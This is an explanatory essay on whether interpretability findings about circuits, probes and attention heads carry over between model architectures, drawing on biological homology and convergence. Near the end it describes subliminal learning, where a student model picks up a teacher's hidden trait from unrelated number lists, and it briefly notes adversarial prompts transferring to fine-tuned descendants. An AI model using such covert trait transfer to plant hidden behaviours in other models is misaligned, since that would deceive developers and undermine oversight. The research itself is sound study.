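# When Interpretability Findings Recur Across Architectures

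## Two reasons why different models may share a mechanism

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of which properties of its input a trained neural network represents and what steps it uses to turn them into an output. Researchers usually study one model at a time. But developers replace their models every few months, sometimes with models of a different design, so much of a result's value depends on whether it also holds for the next model.

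Suppose a laboratory has trained a probe, a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activity to predict whether a statement in the input is true. The probe works well on that model, a Transformer, but the laboratory's next model has a different architecture. The laboratory needs to know whether it can expect the same internal signal there or has to start from scratch. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field, offers no guarantee that results will apply to larger and more advanced architectures. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still listed transfer beyond Transformers among the open problems.

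Two models may share a mechanism because the newer one got it from the older one, or because both got it from a common source. They may also share it because the problem has so few workable solutions that models trained separately end up with the same one. Biologists have had to distinguish between these two causes in animals since the nineteenth century, and much of their vocabulary also applies to models.

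### What researchers look for inside a model

A neural network processes its input in layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called activations. The activations at a layer form a vector $h$ in a space with one dimension per number. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents internally, such as the presence of a curve in an image. In *Zoom In*, an essay that set out much of the field's vocabulary, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed that features correspond to directions in this space, so that the component of $h$ along some vector $v$ grows when the feature is present.

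A direction may or may not coincide with a single neuron, which is one coordinate of $h$. One neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) lays out the usual explanation, which is that a network has more features to represent than neurons and so encodes them in overlapping combinations of neurons. Bereska and Gavves regard the evidence that features are directions as broad but incomplete. Some features, such as the days of the week, form a circle and need more than one dimension.

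A circuit is a set of features, and the weights connecting them, that carries out an identifiable computation. In a simple example from InceptionV1, each curve detector receives positive weights from earlier, cruder curve detectors of similar orientation, arranged along the curve, and negative weights from detectors of the opposite orientation. Olah and colleagues could work out the method from the weights, and when they set the weights of a replacement circuit by hand, it behaved much like the original.

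To build a probe, researchers record activations for labelled inputs and fit a classifier to them. A linear probe, the simplest kind, computes $w \cdot h + b$ from an activation $h$ and classifies the property as present when the result is above zero. A good score means that $h$ contains the information, but not that the model uses it. A powerful enough probe may also be learning to compute the property itself, a concern that Bereska and Gavves raise too. Steering goes further by changing the activations. Researchers replace $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, or subtract the component along $v$, and check whether the model's behaviour changes.

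The laboratory cannot use its old $w$ directly in the new model. The vector has one entry for each activation in a particular layer of a particular network, and after a second training run from a different random starting point, the same coordinates would represent different things. The finding that some direction tracks truth may recur, but the laboratory would have to locate that direction again in the new model or translate the old vector.

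### Three architectures in outline

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. The architectures relevant here differ in how they carry information from earlier tokens to the current position.

A Transformer uses attention to carry forward information from earlier tokens. At every layer, the model computes a score for each earlier position, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and takes a weighted sum of the contents of those positions. Every earlier token stays available, but the computation required grows with the length of the text.

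A state-space model or linear RNN, such as Mamba or Gated DeltaNet, instead keeps a fixed-size state that it updates at each token. In outline, the update is $s_t = A_t s_{t-1} + B_t x_t$, where $x_t$ is the current token's vector and $s_t$ is the state after reading it. Earlier tokens affect the output only through what the state still holds.

The LSTM (long short-term memory network) dates from 1997 and was a standard choice for language before the Transformer. It also keeps a running state, but its update is nonlinear. Gates set how much of the state to erase, how much to write and how much to pass on. They are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the current token and its own previous output. Because each step depends on the previous step's output, an LSTM cannot process a whole training text in parallel. The linear rule in the newer recurrent models largely removes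 that obstacle. Developers also build hybrids that alternate attention layers with recurrent ones.

### The universality hypothesis

The third claim in *Zoom In* is that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." Olah and colleagues called this universality and labelled it speculative. In each of four image classifiers (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50), they had seen curve detectors and units that respond to fine texture on one side and smooth texture on the other, a useful cue for the edge of an object. Some of these low-level features also appeared in models trained on photographs of places rather than on the usual ImageNet collection.

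They called this evidence "anecdotal", which was fair because all four classifiers are convolutional networks, a single broad family of designs. They also warned that two units can be highly correlated without being the same feature. A detector for fur and a detector for dog bodies, for example, will fire on many of the same pictures. A proper demonstration would match features over several layers of many models and then find the same weights connecting those features. If universality held in full, researchers could draw up a periodic table of visual features. If it mostly failed, they would have to pick a few important models and "hope they stop changing every year".

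In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) distinguish two versions of the universality hypothesis. Under strong universality, any two models with similar training will develop the same features, connected in the same circuits. Under weak universality, models' solutions follow common principles, but the features and circuits that implement them vary somewhat arbitrarily from model to model. They tested the hypothesis on small networks with a task from algebra. In one version of the task, the network receives two reorderings of five objects, each from the 120 possible, and has to output the single reordering equivalent to applying both.

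One way to solve the task is to assign to each reordering $a$ a matrix $\rho(a)$ such that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining their reorderings, $\rho(a)\rho(b) = \rho(ab)$. The network stores these matrices, multiplies the two it needs, and scores every candidate answer $c$ by the trace of $\rho(ab)\rho(c^{-1})$, which is largest when $c = ab$. Chughtai and colleagues reported this algorithm in networks of differing architecture and on several different groups of operations. But more than one family of matrices works, and which families a network learned, how many, and in what order changed with the random seed and the training settings. They took these results as good evidence for the weak version and against the strong one.

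Something similar happened with addition that wraps around, as on a clock face. Earlier work by Zhong and colleagues seemed to show that different architectures solve it in different ways, which would refute universality. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) reanalysed the problem and concluded that all the architectures it covered use the same class of geometric shapes. Whether two networks "do the same thing" depended on how researchers described what the networks do.

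The evidence for large models is less clear-cut. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) see a general trend towards similar representations across architectures and datasets. They add that nobody fully knows how far the trend extends, and that the apparent convergence depends heavily on the similarity measure used. In a footnote, they call convergent evolution an apt analogy.

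### Eyes, and the level at which one looks

Humans and octopuses both have camera eyes, in which a lens focuses light onto a sheet of receptors. Biologists call similarity inherited from a common ancestor homology and similarity that arose separately homoplasy. They usually call homoplasy convergence when similar demands produced it. *Using Genetic Networks and Homology to Understand the Evolution of Phenotypic Traits* (McCune and Schimenti, 2012) gives two reasons for classifying these eyes as convergent. The animal family tree implies that the last common ancestor of molluscs and vertebrates had no camera eye, and the two organs differ in the details of their structure and development.

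A gene called Pax6 complicates the case, because both lineages use it to build their eyes. The gene is older than their last common ancestor, but each lineage came to use it for eyes independently. Biologists call this deep homology, meaning that the organs arose separately but from inherited components.

An often-cited 1977 study concluded that photoreceptors had evolved 40 to 65 separate times, more or less from scratch. Findings in the 1990s undermined that conclusion. Rose and Oakley (2007) recount in *The new biology* that researchers found that mutations in corresponding genes cause similar eye defects in fruit flies, mice and humans. The major animal groups also turned out to share the genes for light-sensitive pigments, whereas many lens proteins became part of the eye only recently. Rose and Oakley conclude that "some parts of eyes are homologous and some parts are not".

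A careful statement of homology names both the trait and the level at which it is compared. The wings of birds and bats are homologous as forelimbs, since their common ancestor had forelimbs, but not as wings. A shared component is also weak evidence that whole structures are homologous. The gene Distal-less helps form butterfly eyespots, the tube feet of starfish and the limbs of four-legged animals, but biologists don't consider eyespots and legs the same structure.

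Parallel evolution falls between the two. Biologists use the term when separate lineages started from a similar trait or reached the same result through the same developmental mechanism. In practice, its boundary with convergence is vague. Eyes look convergent as organs, but different lineages independently recruited the same gene, as one would expect in parallel evolution.

### The same terms applied to neural networks

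Two models may share a mechanism because one started from a copy of the other's weights. When a developer takes a released model and trains it a little further on medical text, the new model inherits whatever mechanisms it shares with its parent, unless the further training erased and rebuilt them.

Models trained on the same task may share a mechanism because the task limits which solutions work. The networks that Chughtai and colleagues trained on reorderings started from random weights and had no common ancestor, so their shared algorithm must come from what the task, the network design and the training procedure allowed. Two separately trained Transformers with the same circuit both started with attention layers, a component that people designed once and then copied, so the circuit arose twice from inherited parts. This resembles parallel evolution, as when eyes arose separately using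 the inherited gene Pax6. Compared with a match between two Transformers, a match between a Transformer and a recurrent model is therefore better evidence that the task itself favours the mechanism, at least if the two models do not also share training data.

Different models usually share much of their training data, which makes the two reasons hard to separate, because a corpus plays both roles. In one role, it constrains the models by setting the problem they must solve. English text contains verbs that agree with subjects many words back, and any model that predicts such text well has to keep track of the subject's number somehow. Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that similar representations may ultimately trace back to structure that many datasets share, such as the regular fall-off in word frequencies.

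But models also copy content from their training corpora. If a web page with the wrong date for a battle appears in two corpora, two models may both reproduce that date. They would share the error because they took it from the same page, since nothing about prediction in general favours that date. Either kind of explanation could apply to the laboratory's truth probe. Perhaps any good predictor of human text needs to separate true statements from false ones, or perhaps the probe has picked up what one particular collection of web pages treats as settled. Testing the probe on a second model trained on the same pages would not distinguish these possibilities.

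### Where the analogy fails

Engineers deliberately copy designs from one architecture to another. A team that likes attention can read how it works and add it to a recurrent model within weeks, whereas squid and fish evolved their retinas separately. *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (2026) lists 14 architectural traits that different research groups invented independently three or more times, including attention, gating and three others with five inventions each. It puts the intensity of convergence per lineage at about 50,000 times the biological figure, but that number deserves little weight because it comes from dividing by roughly 20 research groups for AI and by millions of species for biology. It is also hard to establish that the inventions were independent, because research groups read each other's papers. The list covers designs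 that people chose, not mechanisms that training produced inside them.

Model lineages also merge. Developers average the weights of two fine-tuned models into one, or train a new model on the outputs of several older ones, and a family tree cannot represent either. Biological lineages can merge too. Bacteria routinely pass genes between species, and the ancestors of complex cells took in other organisms whole, so Rose and Oakley regard a single universal tree of species as largely an ideal that people impose on the record. As a result, different parts of a model or a bacterium can have different histories.

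The last difference is that researchers can rerun training, which makes networks easier to study than evolution. Stephen Jay Gould argued that a replay of evolution from any earlier point would come out differently, but nobody can run that replay for vertebrates. Chughtai and colleagues trained one of their networks from 50 random seeds. Simon and colleagues stress how easy such experiments are to repeat, with every weight and activation open to measurement. Researchers can also change one ingredient at a time and see whether a mechanism survives, as they have done with the way language models represent numbers. Hardly anyone can afford to train a frontier model twice to settle a question about one circuit, so the reruns mostly involve small models.

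### Why the cause matters for prediction

Medical researchers rely on inherited similarity. Their findings about the mouse liver apply to humans to the extent that both species have kept the liver of a common ancestor. McCune and Schimenti explain that studies of gene regulation in fruit flies can help us understand other animals and even yeast, because the basic machinery is very old and widely conserved. But fruit flies are no use for studying the liver, which only vertebrates have. Finding an inherited trait in one member of a lineage is a reason to expect it in the others, but almost no evidence that it exists outside that lineage.

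When a constraint forces a trait, the trait can appear in species that are not closely related. Marsupial moles, golden moles and true moles belong to separate branches of the mammals, but all three have cone-shaped heads and flattened front claws for digging. Someone who heard of a fourth, unrelated mammal that spends its life tunnelling through soil could reasonably guess that it has similar claws without knowing its ancestry.

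We then need to find out how widely the constraint applies. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis proposes that all sufficiently capable models converge on a single representation of the world. Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) think this is premature. In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, they argue that systems resemble each other where their constraints overlap, and they count architecture, training data and objective among the constraints on an artificial network. A network trained to recognise dog breeds and one trained to find tumours detect different image features, and neither is a failed version of the other. Much of their evidence comes from animals and from comparisons between networks and brains. They allow that every system may share a few representations, so the dispute is about how common such cases are. Whichever side is right, their version is more useful in the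 laboratory because it specifies constraints that researchers can check.

A laboratory's models may share a truth direction because they reuse weights from the same base model. In that case, there is no reason to expect the direction in a new architecture trained from scratch. But if models have to track truth to predict human text, the new model should have the direction too, though probably in different coordinates and perhaps produced by a different circuit. The architecture can also change which mechanisms a model has to learn. A mechanism that retrieves an exact earlier token suits a Transformer, which keeps every token available. A state-space model has to do the same job from a fixed-size state, which can't hold everything in a long enough text.

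## Stating a finding so that it can be checked in another model

Suppose researchers report that head 1 in layer 3 of a Transformer links verbs to their subjects. An attention head is one of several copies of the attention operation that run side by side in a layer, each with its own weights. The head's number is arbitrary, because a layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so swapping two heads along with their weights leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. If the researchers train the same design again on the same data from a different random start, head 6 may do what head 1 did before. Saying that two models have "the same circuit" therefore can't mean that the circuit has the same list of heads in both.

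In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) instead matched heads by what they attend to. They recorded each head's attention weights on 100 prompts, then found the head with the most similar weights in the same layer of each retrained model. A head's stability is the average of these best-match similarities, where 1 means identical attention. They tested 26 designs, all small GPT-style Transformers, with up to 50 training runs each. In one eight-layer design, stability averaged 1.0 in layer 1 but about 0.70 in layer 5, and it also dipped around the middle layers of the other deep designs.

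The high score in layer 1 partly reflects the fact that heads in early layers resemble one another, which makes a good match easy to find. Heads in the middle layers are more distinctive. Stability also depended on the training settings. Switching from the Adam optimizer to AdamW, which shrinks weights differently during training, made heads in the deeper models more stable with almost no drop in performance. A head in one run may therefore have no close counterpart in another run of the same design, so anyone stating a finding has to specify what else is supposed to match.

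### Five kinds of correspondence

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) proposes five axes along which a mechanism in one model may correspond to a mechanism in another. The idea comes from neurophysiology, where researchers match cell types by gene expression, function, timing and connections. The example claims below fill in Trott's templates for an attention head that attends to the previous token.

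| Axis | What has to match | Example claim |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | What the component does | Every model has a head that attends to the previous token. |
| Developmental | When it appears in training | The head appears after about 2 billion tokens in every model. |
| Positional | Its absolute or relative depth | The head is about halfway through the layers in every model. |
| Relational | How it interacts with other components | In every model, a head in the next layer uses its output. |
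| Configurational | Its place in a geometric space | The head's weights lie in the same region of weight space in every model. |

Trott treats the functional axis as the minimum requirement, so two circuits that do different things are not the same circuit, whatever else they share. The other axes add detail, and agreement on several of them makes it more plausible that the circuits are the same. Induction circuits, which continue a repeated sequence by copying what came next the first time, match on four of the five axes.

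A functional match is enough to establish recurrence, but it is weak evidence about the cause. Human and octopus eyes do the same job but evolved separately. To distinguish inheritance from convergence in models, researchers will need evidence beyond a functional match.

The wording of a claim limits which models researchers can test it in. A purely recurrent model has no attention heads, so a claim about their depth can't be true or false of it. But researchers can test the claim "some component makes the previous token's content available at the current position" in both transformers and recurrent models.

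Trott argues that even if automated tools soon find the circuits in every new model, researchers would still need a vocabulary for describing where those circuits agree and differ. Trott is replying to the objection that such tools would make it unnecessary to generalise from old models.

### A test on heads that attend to the previous token

Trott tried out the developmental and positional axes on Pythia, a family of openly released Transformers. The test covered 36 models, nine with different random seeds at each of four sizes (14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters). Trott examined each model at 16 checkpoints (saved copies from different points in training), most of them from the first 1,000 of 143,000 steps.

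Each model read sentences from ten English stories. For each head, Trott computed the average share of attention that a token gives to the one just before it:

$$\text{score} = \frac{a_2 + a_3 + \dots + a_n}{n-1}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the sentence and $a_i$ is the share of token $i$'s attention that goes to its predecessor. The sum starts at the second token because the first has no predecessor. A head that always attends to the previous token scores 1. Trott took the highest value among all heads in a model and followed it through training.

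In all four sizes, that value began to rise sharply at around 1,000 steps, or about 2 billion tokens. A single smooth function of the logarithm of the training step fitted all the models with an $R^2$ of 0.95. The correlation between trajectories averaged 0.99 for two seeds of the same size and 0.95 for two models of different sizes. Larger models started slightly earlier, rose more steeply and peaked higher.

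The models agreed much less on position. In the smallest models, the strongest heads formed in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. Agreement across sizes was low, though the heads tended somewhat towards the middle layers. Trott describes the heads as systematic in "*when* but not *where*" they appear.

The result suggests that something these models have in common determines when such a head forms, but we can't tell from it what that is. All 36 learned from the same data and share a basic design, so the cause could be the text, the architecture, the training recipe or the task of predicting the next token. The shared onset is stronger evidence than the correlations, since any two curves that rise once and then level off will correlate fairly well.

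Trott also measured only where the heads attend. A head may attend to the previous token without its output affecting the prediction, so the functional claim remains untested. Trott chose the case because it was easy, reasoning that findings ought to generalise at least this far if they generalise at all. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) provides a little evidence beyond this case, reporting similar developmental trajectories in a 14-million and a 410-million-parameter Pythia model for heads that may help to resolve ambiguous words.

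### Testing for the same algorithm without describing it

A stronger claim is that two models use the same algorithm. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a way to test this without first describing the algorithm. An interpretation, in their sense, is a human-readable account of the steps a model takes to do a task. Any network that carries out those steps implements the interpretation. Two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

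Under this definition, which models count as equivalent depends on the level of description. If the interpretation treats the whole model as a single step from input to output, all models that give the same answers are equivalent. If it specifies every detail of the computation, almost no models are. Claims of homology depend on the level of comparison in the same way.

Nobody can list every implementation, so Sun and Toneva sample some:

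1. They find the circuit for the task in each model.
2. They make altered copies of each model by changing components outside the circuit. Those components don't affect the task, so the copies should still implement the same interpretation.
3. They record the copies' internal activations on the task. The distance between two copies is the error that remains when a linear function predicts one copy's activations from the other's, taken in both directions.
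4. They check whether a copy is closer to another copy of the same model than to a copy of the other model, and repeat this many times.

Let $p_1$ be the fraction of trials in which copies of the first model were closer to each other, and $p_2$ the same fraction for the second model. The final score, which they call congruity, is

$$1 - |p_1 + p_2 - 1|$$

If the models use the same algorithm, a copy should be closer to another copy of the same model than to a copy of the other model only about half the time. Both fractions are then 0.5 and congruity is 1. If copies of the same model are always closer, both fractions are 1 and congruity is 0. The formula also gives 1 when one fraction is 1 and the other is 0, even though the models are easy to tell apart in that case, so the two fractions are worth reporting separately.

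Sun and Toneva first tested the method on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for it, four that sort the list and two that rely on counting, and built 100 Transformers for each. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm, but averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the score also reflected how closely related the algorithms were.

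In indirect object identification, a standard test in this field, the model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Earlier studies had found one circuit for this in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. A later study found that congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but only 0.13 between them. Both families are Transformers trained to predict text, so a shared architecture and objective did not guarantee a shared algorithm. Two of the cross-family pairs scored higher than the others, for reasons that remain unclear.

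Intermediate congruity scores are hard to interpret. Sun and Toneva found a congruity of 0.48 between GPT-2's ordinary next-token prediction and its ability to name parts of speech, even though these are different tasks. Congruity was higher for tokens that depend heavily on grammar, such as closing brackets and the punctuation at the end of a sentence.

They also prove upper and lower bounds that relate the distance between activations to the difference between interpretations. The proofs assume that the two models' outputs are close and that the activations are roughly linearly related to those outputs. The upper bound loosens as the chosen description allows more varied implementations.

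For trained models, the procedure depends on identifying the circuit correctly in the first step. If the circuit is wrong, changing the components thought to be outside it may also change the algorithm.

### Whether the circuit is stable in its own model

Automated methods find a circuit by scoring every connection (edge) between components. An edge's score is the change in the output when researchers replace the signal along that edge with the signal from a corrupted input, such as the same sentence with different names. They average the scores over a dataset and keep the highest-scoring edges. Testing every edge this way is slow, so most studies estimate the scores from gradients. EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) is a widely used method for doing this.

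Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, argue that a circuit extracted from a model is a statistical estimate and should come with a measure of uncertainty. They worked with GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three simple language tasks. For each, they resampled the dataset 100 times with replacement and extracted a new circuit each time. They compared circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of edges found in both circuits divided by the number found in either. The index averaged only 0.561. Rewording the prompts had less effect, with an average of 0.799.

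Changing the settings of the extraction method could matter more. On a task where the model has to name a year later than the one in the prompt, one combination of settings produced a circuit whose overlap with the median circuit was 0.086. The overlap was even lower for indirect object identification, at 0.071, but that figure deserves less weight because the circuits were poor. They had between 3 and 12 edges and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of inputs.

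Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that researchers should call a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. They note that instability doesn't prove that several circuits are equally correct. Some of it arises because an edge's effect in the model varies from one input to the next, and some comes from the gradient approximation. Better methods can reduce the instability that comes from the approximation. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found that CEAP produced more consistent circuits across samples than EAP-IG, with comparable faithfulness to the model.

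Circuits that look different may still do the same thing. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* with a copying task, in which a model reads A B C D, some unrelated words and then A B C, and should continue with D. They kept the task the same but varied how common the words were in the training data. They extracted circuits with ACDC, which removes edges one at a time when doing so barely changes the output. Three extractions per condition gave 75 circuits from five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

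In the largest model, only 21 to 27% of the edges appeared in all three extractions with words of the same frequency. The methods EAP-IG and ACDC also found different circuits, with a Jaccard index of 0.28 to 0.60 depending on the model. Yet an ACDC circuit from one sample worked almost exactly as well on another sample of the same frequency. In the four larger models, the edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

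The null result would mean little if these tests couldn't detect a real difference, so Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small Transformers on a task with two rules, one requiring copying from the prompt and the other requiring recall of a memorised answer. They confirmed separately that the rules depended on different components. Circuits for the two rules had a Jaccard index of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated extractions of the same rule, and the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

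They also found that the usual way of evaluating circuits can overstate their accuracy. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of any component in the circuit, including edges the method didn't select, so a circuit may pass the test because of edges that aren't in it. For the edges common to all five conditions, keeping these extra edges raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

A low overlap between two models' circuits is hard to interpret. If repeated extractions from one model share only a quarter of their edges, a similar overlap between two models is no evidence that their mechanisms differ. Researchers need to measure the overlap between repeated extractions from each model first, and to test what the circuits do.

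### Whether the circuit is specific to the task

A high overlap can also mislead. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, from five models in the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They first built circuits from whole attention heads and whole MLP blocks (an MLP block is the part of a Transformer layer that processes each position separately). These circuits were consistent across examples of a task. A median of 89% of an example's circuit belonged to the task's common set.

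The circuits were hardly specific to their tasks. With EAP-IG, removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. Circuits for two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56, higher than the 0.23 for circuits that two extraction methods found for the same task. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks.

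When Li and Subramani used individual neurons as the units, the pattern reversed. Removing a task's own circuit lowered performance by 29 points more than removing another task's circuit, but in the median example, only 4% of the circuit belonged to the common set. Sparse autoencoders, which split activations into learned features that are often easier to interpret, gave results similar to those for neurons in the one model where they were tried.

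Someone who finds matching components for addition in two models may have found parts that both models use for everything. As with the gene Distal-less, two systems can share a part and still differ as wholes. A useful control is to check whether one model's addition circuit is more like the other's addition circuit than like the circuit for an unrelated task.

A single task can also involve more than one mechanism. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) varied the wording, complexity or subject matter of four tasks and checked whether a circuit from one variant also worked on another. Of 136 pairs across three models, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in only one and 7 in neither. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit extracted from questions about the first item in a list reproduced 93% of the model's performance on those questions, but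 only 27% on questions about the eighth item.

Rai and colleagues also mixed arithmetic problems with questions about which item was in which box. A single circuit found on the mixture reproduced 92% of Llama-3.1-8B's performance on arithmetic and 70% on the box questions. A circuit found on either task alone failed almost completely on the other. So a circuit can reproduce a model's behaviour well and still combine two separate mechanisms.

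These results are compatible with those of Bayat Makou and colleagues. Changing how common the words are does not change the copying problem, but a longer list or a different sentence structure can change what the model has to do. In both cases, testing a circuit on new inputs was more informative than comparing lists of edges. The statement of a finding should therefore specify the inputs it covers, since task names such as "addition" or "indirect object identification" may be too broad.

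### Four versions of one claim

"GPT-2 and Pythia use the same circuit to identify the indirect object" is too vague to test. A better version would first specify the inputs, for instance active sentences with two names, one of which occurs twice. Researchers could then test four claims, each of which adds a requirement to the one before:

1. Both models contain a component whose output raises the score of the name that occurs only once.
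2. In both models, removing this component causes more wrong answers than removing a random component of the same kind, and does more damage to this task than to an unrelated one. The result holds for new samples of sentences and for a second extraction method.
3. In both models, the component depends on an earlier one that detects the repeated name, and cutting only the connection between the two removes most of the effect.
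4. At this level of description, both models carry out the same steps. If researchers alter everything outside the circuits, the copies of one model are no easier to distinguish from copies of the other than from each other. The measure they use can distinguish models that are known to differ.

None of these claims includes a layer or head number, so researchers could also test them on a recurrent model. They could add a claim about timing or depth to any of the four. Sun and Toneva found an average congruity of 0.13 for GPT-2 and Pythia, which is evidence against the fourth claim for these models, but the first three could still be true.

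## Working out how the models are related

To judge how much evidence a recurring finding provides, researchers need to know how the models are related. Suppose a finding holds in ten more models. If all ten are fine-tuned versions of one Llama model, researchers have learned little more than they would have from testing one, because each version started with the mechanism already in its weights. If ten developers trained the models from scratch on different data, the result is much better evidence that models tend to learn this mechanism for the task.

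### What two models can share

Two models can be related in several ways at once. The table lists them roughly from closest to loosest.

| What the models share | How they come to share it | What both could have as a result |
|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | Someone fine-tunes one model to make the other, or fine-tunes both from the same base. | Whole circuits and directions, in nearly the same coordinates |
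| Outputs | A developer trains one model on text or probabilities that the other produced. | Behaviour, including habits and errors |
| Random starting weights | Two training runs begin from the same random numbers. | A common starting point, but nothing learned |
| Corpus | Both models learn from the same or overlapping text. | Facts, mistakes and statistical patterns in that text |
| Tokenizer | Both models split text into tokens by the same rules. | The same units to work with, such as whole numbers or single digits |
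| Architecture template | Both developers use the same published design. | The same kinds of component, such as attention heads |

Fine-tuning is the clearest case of inheritance, and the new model inherits the base model's weaknesses too. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence from adversarial prompts, which are inputs optimised to make a model misbehave. Prompts developed on a base model work better on its fine-tuned versions than prompts developed on an unrelated model.

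Distillation means training one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The student may start from the teacher's own weights, from a different base model or from random weights, so the label "distilled" doesn't show how closely the two models are related.

The order in the table also depends on the finding. For a claim about how models add numbers, a shared tokenizer could matter more than a shared corpus, because the tokenizer determines whether "482" is one token or three.

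### Inferring ancestry that developers do not disclose

On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, developers can name the base model they started from. Ogawa and colleagues point out that this is optional and that the site has no way to verify it. Even records made for research can be wrong. PolyPythia is a suite of small models that researchers use to study the effect of random seeds. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found that the models meant to differ only in their starting weights had not been initialized with different seeds, so they had to train replacements.

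A model's outputs contain some evidence of its history. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, adapted a method from population genetics, which compares populations by how often each variant of a gene (an allele) occurs in them. They treat a prompt as a gene and the model's continuation as the allele. Each model continues 128 short snippets of mathematics or code 32 times each, and only the first four characters of a continuation count, so that models with different tokenizers are comparable. The similarity of two models is

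$$S = \frac{\sum_{g}\sum_{a} P_1(a|g)\,P_2(a|g)}{\sqrt{\sum_{g}\sum_{a} P_1(a|g)^2 \;\sum_{g}\sum_{a} P_2(a|g)^2}}$$

where $P_1(a|g)$ is how often the first model gives continuation $a$ to prompt $g$. If one model always continues a prompt with "then" and another does so half the time and otherwise writes "thus", their similarity on that prompt is $0.5/\sqrt{1 \times 0.5}$, or about 0.71. The distance between models is $-\log S$, and a standard algorithm called neighbour joining turns the table of distances into a tree.

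For five fine-tuned descendants of Mistral 7B whose history is documented, the mathematics prompts gave exactly the right tree. The code prompts gave the right branching but put the root in the wrong place. Across 111 open and 45 closed models, the method mostly grouped models by family. It also placed OPT, Pythia and one of the Falcon models close together, although none of them descends from another. Yax and colleagues attribute this to training data, since each learned from its own version of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

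PhyloLM therefore measures relatedness of any kind, and possibly convergence too, since two models may give the same continuation because it is the best one. It would be circular to infer ancestry from similar behaviour and then use that ancestry to explain the same behaviour. Biologists avoid this problem by building the family tree from traits other than the one they want to explain, and interpretability researchers could do the same by using prompts unrelated to the mechanism they are studying.

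*Witness Overlap* (2026) separates two easily confused tasks, detecting that models belong to one family and working out which models descend from which within it. Recent methods do well at detection. In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) sort a model's free-form answers into a small set of possible decisions, so that changes in wording don't matter, and check whether a second model makes the same decisions. In 770 pairs from 56 public models, they identified 87.8% of the related pairs and wrongly flagged 1% of the unrelated ones.

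It is harder to tell which of two related models came from the other, because similarity is symmetric. Ogawa and colleagues use the fact that fine-tuning raises the probability a model assigns to its training examples, and that its descendants keep much of the increase. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a base model on medical questions to make model B, then fine-tunes B on legal questions to make model C. C assigns higher probability than the base model to both kinds of example, but higher probability than B only to the legal ones. A rise in probability from one model to another on exactly one task suggests a parent and child, a rise on several suggests a more distant ancestor, and a fall means the order is backwards. Their method, TRACE-Edge, scores every ordered pair of models this way and finds the tree with the highest total score.

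TRACE-Edge identified the correct parent for 74% of models in 25 trees that its developers built, compared with about 17% for random guessing in a tree of seven models. Those tests used the actual fine-tuning examples. The method also assumes that the investigator knows every fine-tuning task and has every model in the tree, which will rarely be true of models found online. When the weights are public, investigators can compare them directly. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) does this with fingerprints computed from the weight matrices, and an earlier method, MoTHer, uses statistics of the weights to also infer which model descends from which. Neither approach helps with a commercial model available only through an API.

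### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Training on another model's outputs is especially hard to trace, because the outputs may not mention what they pass on. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can pick up a trait from a teacher's data even when the data has nothing to do with the trait. They called this subliminal learning. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the basic experiment:

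1. They instructed a teacher model to love a particular animal, such as pandas.
2. They had it continue lists of numbers, and discarded any output that was not a correctly formatted list.
3. They fine-tuned a student, which started from the same model as the teacher, on 10,000 of these lists.
4. They asked the student for its favourite animal and compared its answers with those of a control student, which had learned from numbers written without the instruction.

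Cloud and colleagues found that the trait passed to students that shared the teacher's base model but mostly did not pass to others. Their mathematical explanation is that, under certain conditions, a student that starts from the same weights as the teacher and learns to imitate any of its outputs will become more like the teacher in general, including in ways those outputs don't show.

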